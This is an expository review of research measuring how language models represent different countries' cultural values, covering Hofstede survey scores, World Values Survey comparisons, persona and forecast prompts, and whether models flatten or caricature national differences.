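Among other countries, the models named Japan and the United States most often. Japan came first in five models, tied with the United States in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and came second in GPT-4o mini and Command R. In 10,560 English answers, the eight models named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. Japan was less prominent in politics and history, and the United States led in geography and the economy. The models were instructed to choose a place, however, and might not mention any country when answering an ordinary question.

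The two kinds of default are easy to confuse because Japan appears in both. Only one of the study's 11 topics covers beliefs and values; others include food, film industries and rivers. The researchers recorded which country an answer named, not which values it endorsed. India came up about twice as often as Germany (197 mentions per language against 92) when answers in each country's own official languages are excluded. Yet in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's experiment, the neutral answers closely matched those of Germans and hardly matched those of Indians.

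Models can also misrepresent countries that are mentioned often. In the same experiment, prompts aimed at Japan produced the highest power distance of the 11 countries, although Japan's published Hofstede score is the fourth lowest among them. The models' answers fit Japan's reputation for hierarchy better than its score.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined when in training the concentration on a few countries appears. They compared eight models before and after post-training, in English only, and measured how evenly the mentions were spread, on a scale where 1 means that all the places named come up equally often. The spread became less even in seven models, falling from 0.81 to 0.63 in Mistral-7B, while Gemma-2-9B barely changed (0.70 to 0.71). Most of the models named more countries after post-training, but they named a few of them, mainly the United States and Japan, more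 often than before.

Four versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, show where in training the score changed. It changed most during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. In OLMo-2-7B, the score dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 at this stage and ended at 0.64 after the remaining steps. In the larger OLMo-2-32B, it fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then rose to 0.71.

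The example answers used in fine-tuning are therefore a plausible source of the concentration. But a model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than answering questions, so the researchers had to rephrase the prompts as sentences to complete. This difference in how the models respond may explain part of the change. The comparison also covers only which countries the models mention, and their answers to value surveys may change at a different stage of training.

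## Asking a model for the values of an average citizen

A model's default answers match survey results from some countries much better than others, so researchers often name a country in the prompt and check whether the answers move towards that country's results. They may ask about the average citizen, tell the model to answer as one, or ask it to predict what one would say. The result depends on which of these they choose and how they score the answers.

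### ChatGPT's answers for five countries

Yong Cao and colleagues ran one of the earliest experiments of this kind in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (2023). They asked ChatGPT the 24 value questions of the VSM 2013 for the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain. They rewrote the questions in the third person and opened each with a phrase such as "For an average American", so that ChatGPT would not answer for itself. They then repeated the questions in English with an opening that referred to the country's "culture setting", and in the main language of each country except the United States. If ChatGPT didn't pick an option, they asked again until it did.

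Hofstede's formulas turn the answers into scores on the six dimensions. The formula for power distance is:

Power distance = 35 × (Q7 − Q2) + 25 × (Q20 − Q23) + C

Q7 asks how important it is to be consulted by one's boss about decisions, and Q2 asks how important it is to have a boss one can respect, both from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of little or no importance). Q20 is the question about subordinates who are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Q23 asks whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers choose the constant C, often to bring the scores between 0 and 100. If a country's average answers to Q7, Q2, Q20 and Q23 are 2, 1.5, 3 and 2, its score is 35 × 0.5 + 25 × 1 + C, or 42.5 + C.

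The multipliers are so large that a small change in one answer can change the score considerably. ChatGPT's answers for the average American were 2.5, 2, 2 and 2, which give 17.5 + C. All 17.5 points came from one answer, which the researchers recorded as 2.5 because ChatGPT's reply fell between "very important" and "of moderate importance".

Cao and colleagues set every C to zero. For each country, they ranked the six dimension scores and compared this ranking with that of Hofstede's published scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The table shows these correlations and the number of questions, out of 24, on which two versions of the prompt produced the same answer.

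| Country | Same answer, both English prompts | Same answer, "average" prompt and local language | Correlation, "average" prompt | Correlation, "culture setting" prompt | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 | – | 0.70 | 0.41 | – |
| China | 14 | 19 | −0.77 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Germany | 17 | 18 | −0.66 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Japan | 17 | 10 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
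| Spain | 17 | 14 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

### Whether ChatGPT fits Americans best

The researchers concluded that ChatGPT aligned best with American culture, mainly because of the correlation of 0.70. But each correlation is calculated from only six points, so it has to exceed about 0.81 before the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the two rankings were unrelated) drops below the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the 14 correlations is that strong. The p-value for the American result is 0.12, and the lowest, 0.07, is for the negative correlation for China.

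The correlations also change with the wording and language of the prompt. The American correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.41 when the prompt mentioned a culture setting instead of an average American. For China, ChatGPT gave the same answers in English and Chinese to 19 of the 24 questions, but the differences on the other five changed the correlation from −0.77 to 0.54.

The choice of constants can change which country's scores correlate best with the model's, even when the model's answers stay the same. Each dimension has its own constant, C, so changing it moves that dimension up or down in every country's ranking of dimensions. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) chose constants that centre the range of scores on each dimension at 50. Applying their rule to ChatGPT's answers to the "average" prompt lowers the American correlation to 0.54 and raises the Japanese one from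 −0.06 to 0.54, so the United States no longer leads.

Cao and colleagues also concluded that English prompts flatten the differences between countries and pull the answers towards American culture. In one of their examples, ChatGPT rated time for personal life as of utmost importance to the average Japanese person when prompted in English, but as only moderately important when prompted in Japanese. The dimension scores offer little support for this conclusion, though. Across the four countries tested in both English and the local language, the gap between the highest and lowest score was the same size in both languages on three dimensions, smaller in English on two, and larger in English on one.

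Countries can still be compared with each other, because C is the same for every country and cancels out when one country's score is subtracted from another's. Judged by Hofstede's published scores, ChatGPT's English answers to the "average" prompt correctly placed the other four countries above or below the United States in 16 of 24 cases, and its local-language answers did so in 17. Guessing would get 12 right on average. ChatGPT therefore seems to have had some information about how the countries differ, but there is little sign that the local language helped. In English, it also scored the average Chinese person as more individualist than the average American, a large mistake given that Hofstede's published scores are 20 for China and 91 for the United States.

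ChatGPT's account of a nation's values could also change during a conversation. It first rated interesting work as highly important to the average Chinese person (1.5 on the scale from 1 to 5). When told that a Chinese friend of the user found such work unimportant, it changed the rating to 3.5. A general description of Chinese values moved the rating only to 2.5. The researchers had intended the remark about the friend as irrelevant information and wrote that ChatGPT could keep its own view despite it, but their scores contradict this.

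In an experiment that avoided the constants, Masoud and colleagues told models to act as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country, then checked the order of the three on each dimension. GPT-4 misplaced the United States on all six dimensions but China on only two. An order of three populations contains little information, so this does not show that GPT-4 understood China well, but it weakens the general conclusion that models do best with American culture.

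### Comparing differences instead of scores

Hofstede's published scores also contain constants whose values nobody has reported, so it is impossible to know how far a model's scores are from a country's. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, credit this objection to *LLMs and Cultural Values*.

The objection applies to Luther and Brown, who gave the VSM to six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and added up each model's distances from a country on the six dimensions. Most models were closer to the United States than to China, including DeepSeek-V3, which was 68.5 points from the United States when asked in English with no country named. GPT-4 was an exception, at 127.75 points from China and 191.75 from the United States. The researchers called an average distance of 15 to 20 points per dimension a "soft alignment". On the scores in Hofstede's 2010 book, a respondent who scored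 50 on every dimension would be 109 points from the United States and 159 from China. The distance from the United States is about 18 points per dimension, so this respondent would count as softly aligned with it without leaning towards any value.

Real models may come close to this. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' scores for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. A country can therefore appear to be a model's best match because its published scores are moderate.

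Subtracting one country's scores from another's avoids the problem and is closer to the survey's purpose. The rules in Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* limit its use to comparing matched samples from two or more societies.

Asseri and Asseri followed this approach with JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV generates no text and only returns a probability for each answer option. They wrote 12 Saudi personas and 12 matching American ones. Each persona specified a country and, in most cases, a gender, an age group or both. They asked the 24 questions in English and Arabic and worded the requests in eight ways, collecting 288,000 answers. For each pair of personas, they subtracted the American scores from the Saudi ones. The table compares the average English result with two human benchmarks, Hofstede's published scores and a 2021 Saudi survey by Almutairi and colleagues.

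| Dimension | Hofstede, Saudi minus US | Almutairi, Saudi minus US | JEV in English, Saudi minus US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +32 | +36.8 |
| Individualism | −66 | −43 | −73.6 |
| Masculinity | −2 | −19 | +9.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +18 | +15.5 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | +1 | −33.0 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −54 | −43.2 |

Each column can be pictured as an arrow in a space with six axes, one for each dimension. We can measure how far JEV's arrow reaches in the direction of Hofstede's arrow by multiplying the two columns row by row, adding the products (about 7,751) and dividing by the sum of Hofstede's squared differences (8,897). By this measure, JEV covered 87% of Hofstede's difference. In Arabic, it covered 62%.

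This percentage leaves out errors in other directions. The distance between the tips of the two arrows, which includes those errors, was 62% of the length of Hofstede's arrow in English and 60% in Arabic. A model that made no distinction between Saudis and Americans would score 100%, so JEV removed about 40% of that error. Long-term orientation, on which JEV reversed the difference between the two countries, accounts for more than half of the squared distance in English.

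The reversal comes largely from two questions. JEV's Saudi personas expressed more national pride than its American ones and attached more importance to doing a friend a service, and Hofstede's formula counts both towards a short-term orientation. Neither benchmark supports a 33-point gap in that direction. Whether JEV exaggerated the difference in indulgence depends on the benchmark, since its gap was nearly three times Hofstede's but smaller than Almutairi's. The benchmarks are themselves uncertain because they come from unmatched samples, and Gerlach and Eriksson note that country data come from the original survey, not from a revised version such as the VSM 2013.

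To find out why the Arabic difference was smaller, Asseri and Asseri mixed the languages of the instructions and questions, using a prompt style common for chatbots. With English questions, JEV covered 103.5% of the difference when the instructions were in English and 97.2% when they were in Arabic. With Arabic questions, it covered about 70% whichever language the instructions were in. The language of the questions seems to matter more than that of the instructions, although the researchers tested only one Arabic translation. In Arabic, the Saudi and American personas gave almost the same answers about having two bosses and never breaking an organisation's rules.

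Adding detail to the personas also weakened the effect of nationality. In English, JEV covered 95.7% of Hofstede's difference when a persona named only the country, and 84.9% when it also gave a gender and an age group. Age itself had large effects. Older Saudi personas scored 57.6 points lower on individualism than young ones, a gap nearly as large as the one between Saudis and Americans.

### Right answers for stereotyped reasons

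Comparing answers to single questions avoids the constants. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this with 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They compared the probabilities an Anthropic model gave to the options with the shares of people who chose them. When they asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers became most similar to those of people in that country.

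Some errors remained large despite the average improvement. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Among Russians, 42.1% called it acceptable and about 31% called it unacceptable, a share similar to that in the United States. With no country named, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked about someone from Russia, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" only 0.5%. Its explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality. The model overgeneralised by attributing a minority view to most of the country.

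The model could also choose the most common answer and still justify it with a stereotype. When asked about Turkey, it answered that most people there would let the government prevent statements that call for violent protests, the option 57% of Turkish respondents chose. One reason it gave was that deference to authority was still common in Turkey compared with Western democracies. A score based on the chosen option would count this answer as a success. When the researchers asked the same question in Turkish without naming the country, the model defended free speech.

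This experiment tested one model from 2023, which was pre-trained mostly on English text. Newer models also respond to country prompts, but how much they improve depends on what the prompt asks them to do.

### Telling, impersonating and forecasting

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions, covering 13 countries and seven languages. It compared three ways of naming a country in the prompt. One told the model about its user ("I am from Egypt"), another gave it a persona ("Answer as if you are from Egypt"), and a third asked for a forecast ("How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"). The researchers also asked the questions in the local language without naming a country.

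For each question, they measured the distance between the model's answer and the answers of people in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted this distance from the distance for the model's default answer in English. A positive result means the prompt brought the model's answer closer to the answers of people in the country.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
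|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, which improved about equally with all three ways of naming the country. The gains were modest. The forecast prompt cut GPT-5.4's distance from the survey, initially 0.343, by about a fifth. It moved the model's answers by 0.261 on average, so much of the movement brought them no closer to the survey. Gemini's score is slightly higher but covers fewer questions, because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecast prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

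All the prompts, including those asking for forecasts, ended with an instruction to choose the option closest to the model's own view if it was unsure. This may have blurred the difference between predicting someone else's answer and giving one's own.

Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because each model gave one answer per question while people within a country gave different answers. On a yes/no question, the majority answer gets the best possible score, so a model could score well and still treat everyone in a country as alike.

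The gains were largest for countries whose values differ sharply from the models' defaults. Jordan, Egypt, India and China consistently had some of the largest gains, and questions about religion improved more than any other topic for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, the forecast prompt brought GPT-5.4's answers only 0.010 to 0.025 closer and moved Qwen's further away. Part of the reason is that the answers for these countries needed less change, but the models changed them anyway.

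Trust in institutions was harder to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much people in India trust institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. It also predicted that Argentinians and Colombians would be more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic. These errors and the gains on religion fit the suggestion that models draw partly on a country's reputation.

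### Whether forced choices mean anything

All these experiments make a model choose from a fixed list, which few users do. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz in which people agree or disagree with 62 political propositions. When the prompt listed the options but did not insist on a choice, all ten models often declined to pick one, and four never picked any. In most of the replies that the researchers sampled, the model stressed that an AI has no opinions.

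Most models answered more often when instructed to choose, but their answers were not stable. Röttger and colleagues worded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across these wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and a version of Mistral 7B did so on 14. The researchers also asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear side. On about one proposition in three, the models mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. The reverse never happened, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself encouraged agreement. The researchers recommend limiting claims about a model's values to the setting tested.

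Asking about an average citizen avoids part of this objection. A model that declines to give its own opinions can still estimate other people's, and GPT-5.4 answered nearly all of the forecast questions. But wording may affect a model's estimates as much as its opinions.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of question format with differences between countries. They asked five models 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection, changing only the order of the options and whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Researchers who use only one format could therefore mistake its effect for a cultural difference.

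They also tested country prompts, and the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Using software to tune the prompt on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.9. By this measure, a country's answers were still closer to another country's than to a model's. The comparison may be unfair to the models, because national averages tend to lie close together and can fall between two options, whereas a model has to choose one.

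Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent national preference. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they forced GPT-4o to favour one of two countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison. This undermines the claim that the forced choices revealed a deep bias, though a neutral option could still hide a slight leaning.

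Other researchers have found models to be more consistent. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, wrote more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics and compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations and free text. Large models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o were about as consistent as the 165 people in the study, or more so. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, and value surveys cover many such topics. Röttger and colleagues may have found less consistency partly because they tested paraphrases on only GPT-3.5 and a small version of Mistral.

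Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models' values were relatively consistent within one language but not between languages. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by citing evidence that models lean in the same political direction on different questionnaires. Even in the paraphrase test by Röttger and colleagues, both models stayed on the libertarian left of the compass, although their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's. Khan and colleagues themselves write that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

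However, a model can be consistent and still be inaccurate. JEV gave almost identical answers when Asseri and Asseri repeated a request, yet it reversed long-term orientation in all eight designs.

Comparing countries under the same prompt removes the effect of wording only to the extent that it shifts every country's answers equally. That shared shift cancels out, just as the constant C does. In the JEV experiment, the overall direction of the Saudi–American difference was the same in all eight designs, but its size varied. In Arabic, the share of Hofstede's difference that JEV covered ranged from 42% to 72%, depending only on how the researchers formulated the request.

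## Are differences between countries made too small or too large?

Naming a country in a prompt can move a model's answers in the right direction, but too little or too far. In some experiments published in 2026, models made countries look much more alike than surveys do, and in others they made countries look much more different. Much of this conflict seems to come from differences in the prompts and in how researchers measured the gap between two countries.

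### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The most extensive evidence that models understate differences between countries comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, by Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and Pontus Strimling. They tested four models against a survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated everyday behaviour from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The survey covered 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party. They asked each model to estimate every society's average rating of each scenario, repeated every request five times and averaged the replies.

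For each scenario, they divided the standard deviation of the models' estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. This ratio shows how large the estimated differences are relative to those in the survey, but not whether they are between the right societies. They also correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies to check whether a model identified the societies where people find the behaviour more acceptable.

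| Model | Size of differences, relative to the survey | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

Some of the survey's variation is noise, because a typical average is based on only about 54 ratings. Correcting for this raises the sizes to between 47% and 54%. A similar correction, which also allows for inconsistency in the models' replies, raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

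Within a single society, the models exaggerated differences between scenarios rather than shrinking them. Their ratings of the 150 scenarios were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as the survey ratings, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83 to 0.87. The models' ratings reflected which behaviours people generally find more acceptable, but were much less informative about where people find a given behaviour more acceptable.

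Accuracy varied with the behaviour. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey results at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that respondents often called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in these behaviours, though 15 behaviours are too few to settle this.

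Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation cannot explain the gap between their answers. The researchers checked how closely each model's estimated gap followed the gap in the survey from scenario to scenario, on a measure where 1 means full recovery and 0 means no relationship. No model recovered the gap in either language, with scores ranging from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic.

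Using local languages helped somewhat more across a wider group of 16 societies, where it removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in the size of differences between societies. But larger differences were not always more accurate. In a follow-up with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models.

The benchmark's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents were students. This probably does not explain the low correlations, because when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt.

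Some flattening is sensible when information is scarce, because estimates near the world average avoid large errors. Squared error is smallest when the spread of the estimates equals the spread of the real averages multiplied by the correlation between estimates and real averages. The models' correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 would therefore justify differences about 23% to 33% as large as the real ones, but their differences were 43% to 49% as large. If GPT-5 rated a behaviour one point more acceptable in one society than in another, the expected gap in the survey would be only about 0.55 points (its correlation of 0.27 divided by its relative spread of 0.49). This rough calculation uses averages over 150 scenarios, but it suggests that the models understated how much societies differ overall while overstating many of the particular differences they reported.

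### Measuring caricature

Early research on caricature in language models concerned groups within a society. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as people described by their race, gender, age or politics. They counted a text as a caricature if it exaggerated the persona's defining characteristics and software could distinguish it from what GPT-4 wrote for an unspecified "person".

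The measure of exaggeration compared each text with two reference sets written by GPT-4, one about the topic without a persona and one for the persona without a topic. A score near 0 meant the text resembled the first set, and a score near 1 meant it resembled the second. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, GPT-4's nonbinary persona wrote mainly about identity. In the forum setting, scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and general topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones.

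The method needs no survey, which makes it suitable for free text. But because both reference sets come from GPT-4, a high score shows only that the text reflected the persona at the expense of the topic, not that the simulated groups differed more than real ones do.

Chae and colleagues provide that comparison for countries with a measure called Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP). For each survey question, they average the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight. They then use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, to measure how far each country lies from that average:

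CD = the mean of D(country's distribution, average distribution) over all countries and questions

CDP = CD of the simulated answers ÷ CD of the survey answers

A CDP of 100% means that the simulated countries diverge as much as the real ones. Lower values indicate flattening and higher values caricature.

In the earlier two-country example, 70% of people in A and 45% in B say yes, so the average is 57.5%. A diverges from it by about 0.0122 and B by about 0.0113, so CD is about 0.012. If a model gives everyone their country's majority answer, A rises to 100% and B falls to 0%. The average becomes 50%, and each country diverges from it by 0.311. CDP is therefore about 2,600%, although the gap between the countries has only quadrupled.

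For moderate changes, CDP grows roughly with the square of the gap, so it exaggerates changes in the gap. Shrinking the gap from 25 points to 5, a fifth of its size, reduces CDP to about 4%. As a rule of thumb, a CDP of 25% corresponds to differences half the real size, and a CDP of 400% to differences twice the real size. The rule fails when a model makes a country nearly unanimous, as the majority-answer example shows.

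### What happened when personas became more detailed

Chae and colleagues used six World Values Survey questions, on topics such as abortion, trust and national pride, in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They simulated 300 respondents per country with each of four models and three kinds of persona. The first kind specified only the country, the second expanded a one-line description into a short character profile, and the third listed details such as education, religion, personality and hobbies. The table shows the resulting CDP.

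| Model | Country only | Short profile | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 289% | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 461% | 68% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 439% | 61% | 27% |
| Llama-2-13B | 184% | 44% | 14% |

A personality test with respondents from three countries gave similar results. Across both questionnaires, CDP was 184% to 501% when the prompt named only the country and 14% to 59% when it gave a detailed persona. The same models could therefore exaggerate or understate differences between countries, depending on the prompt.

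Researchers who check only how well each country matches its own survey could easily choose the detailed personas, which flatten the differences between countries most. These personas had the smallest average divergence from the human answers in six of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire. Even erasing all differences between the six countries would add little to the error on this check. If every country had the average distribution of the real answers, the mean divergence from the survey would be only 0.022, compared with a median of 0.235 in the actual simulations.

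The design of the personas probably contributed to both extremes. The country-only prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" from the country, and was the same for all 300 respondents. Their answers could differ only through chance in the text generation, so near-unanimity is unsurprising. The detailed personas drew their religion, politics and other attributes from the same list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan was as likely to have a given religion as a simulated Australian. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the flattening.

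### Why the experiments disagree

The findings might conflict because the tasks differed. Eriksson and colleagues asked models to estimate a society's average rating, and cautious estimates make differences between countries smaller. Chae and colleagues had models answer repeatedly as a person from a country, which encourages majority answers and so can produce caricature.

Other experiments show that this cannot be the whole explanation. Wang had Qwen 2.5-7B answer as individual respondents. Its national averages varied 22% as much as the real ones when the personas contained little beyond the country, and 28% as much when they contained full profiles. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports a similar result for life satisfaction. In the human data, after adjusting for factors such as income and health, the effect of living in a given country rather than the United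 States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. In the predictions of four models, these effects were typically between −0.5 and +0.5.

Role-play about a whole country can also make differences between countries too small. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Country prompts moved the answers towards the target country's position, but consistently not far enough. Eriksson and colleagues asked directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a society, without mentioning survey respondents, and the differences were still only 46% to 55% of their measured size.

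Whether differences look too small or too large may depend more on the measure than on the task. Suppose the real averages in two countries are 4 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and people within each country disagree widely. A model answers 6 for everyone in the first country and 7 for everyone in the second. The gap between the averages has shrunk from four points to one, which is flattening. But the simulated populations have no answer in common, so the model's CD is 0.311, the highest possible value for two countries. CDP will indicate caricature unless the real distributions also barely overlap. Country also explains all the variance in the simulated answers, because the answers don't vary within either country.

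Measuring how much of the variance country explains can show caricature (differences that are too large) where comparing averages would show flattening (differences that are too small). *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used such a measure with four models and 16 World Values Survey questions. The models answered as personas defined by country, age group, sex, education level and type of settlement. When the models gave single answers, belonging to a group such as a country explained more of the variance than it did among real people, by a median of 3 to 14 percentage points depending on the model.

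Part of that excess may come from small samples. Chen and colleagues simulated only about 91 respondents per question but calculated the human figures from the full survey of more than 90,000 people. Small groups differ more by chance than large ones. If 91 people in ten groups answered at random, group membership would appear to explain about 10% of the variance. But chance differences are much too small to explain the result for American politics, where political views explained about 10% of the variance in real people's attitudes to gender roles and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

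Wang's results, by contrast, suggest that Qwen makes differences between countries too small, even relative to the variation within them. With full profiles, which contained 20 details about each respondent, Qwen's answers varied about 59% as much within a country as real people's, while its national averages varied only 28% as much. If country explained 10% of the variance in real answers, it would explain only about 2.4% of the variance in simulated ones. This agrees with the flattening that Chae and colleagues found with detailed personas.

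The most likely explanation is therefore that models often place national averages too close together, and that caricature appears when they also make people within each country too alike. Adding varied personal details restores some disagreement within countries, which can turn caricature back into flattening. This is an inference from experiments that used different models, questions and countries. No experiment gave the same model all of these tasks and compared both the averages and the full distributions.

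Whether a model makes differences between countries too small or too large also depends on the subject of the question. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with survey data. The model shrank the differences between WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest, but left those within each group largely unchanged. On political violence, however, its answers became more dispersed. A model can also caricature a country's views on a single question without its answers being unanimous, as happened when Durmus and colleagues asked a model about Russians' views on sex between unmarried adults.

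### Whether models do better on Western countries

If a model overestimates a value in some regions and underestimates it in others, the order of countries can change as well as the distances between them. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT models to estimate the moral values of the average person in 48 countries. They compared the estimates with 90,802 people's answers to a questionnaire on care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

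*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that language models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The pattern did not hold for all six values, since the models underestimated equality and purity in most countries. The models still underestimated non-Western values when the researchers prompted them in local languages and compared the results with 4,666 new respondents in nine countries.

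When a model's estimates are too high for Western countries and too low for others, the effect on a comparison depends on the real difference. If Moroccans report more moral concern than Canadians, the error shrinks the gap or reverses it, and if Canadians report more, the error exaggerates the gap.

The size of the error is somewhat uncertain because of limitations in the human survey data. Respondents took the main survey online, so they may have been more educated or globally connected than other people in their countries, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. People in different countries may also use a five-point scale differently. If people in a country tend to agree with any statement, a model that does not reproduce this tendency will appear to underestimate their moral concern.

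Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, also found that models did better on Western countries. They tested 20 models released between 2020 and 2025 against the World Values Survey and a Pew survey. For each country and moral topic, a model had to recall the local norms, reason about them and give a score from −1 to 1. Claude 3 Opus did best, and its scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the World Values Survey. The average correlation across models was about 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions.

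The correlation of 0.90 does not necessarily conflict with the 0.23 to 0.33 found for everyday norms, because the two figures measure different things. Mohammadi and colleagues pooled 1,045 combinations of country and topic. A model can score well on a pooled measure by separating acts that people almost everywhere condemn from acts that many accept, even if it has little information about how countries differ. In Wang's data, Qwen's correlation with the survey was 0.82 when Wang pooled all questions and countries, but the median was only 0.44 when Wang compared countries on one question at a time.

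The regional gap is also weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it first appears. Eriksson and colleagues found smaller errors for more developed societies in all four models. But those societies also had more typical norms and more varied ratings across scenarios, both of which were associated with smaller errors. Adjusting for these two features removed most or all of the advantage. The models also recovered more of a society's departure from the world average in Asia than in any other region, with an average of 26% to 44% depending on the model, compared with 18% to 29% in the West.

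### Advice for Japanese users

Japan may be a case where models' everyday advice puts countries in the wrong order. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. Except in an English baseline for the United States, the prompts indicated which of ten countries the user came from through their language, an explicit statement or both. Two other language models rated the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the paper compared these ratings with scores based on the World Values Survey.

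On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey score, by 0.43 points, and the difference was in the same direction for all three models. Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries. Yet when an English prompt named the user's country, the advice for Japan averaged 3.50, the same as for China and Mexico, and only the advice for India was more collectivist. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models reproduce an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented.

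That conclusion depends on survey scores with serious problems. The audit uses question 45 of the World Values Survey to measure attitudes to divorce, but according to the question list in Chae and colleagues, the question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Japan receives the maximum score of 5 on this question, and the audit uses that score as the benchmark for both marriage dilemmas. The mislabelling alone does not produce the Japanese result, because the gap increases to −0.48 when those dilemmas and the one about a wife's career are left out. But two of the remaining seven dilemmas use the importance of religion as their benchmark, and Japan scores 5 there too, although a country can be secular without being individualist.

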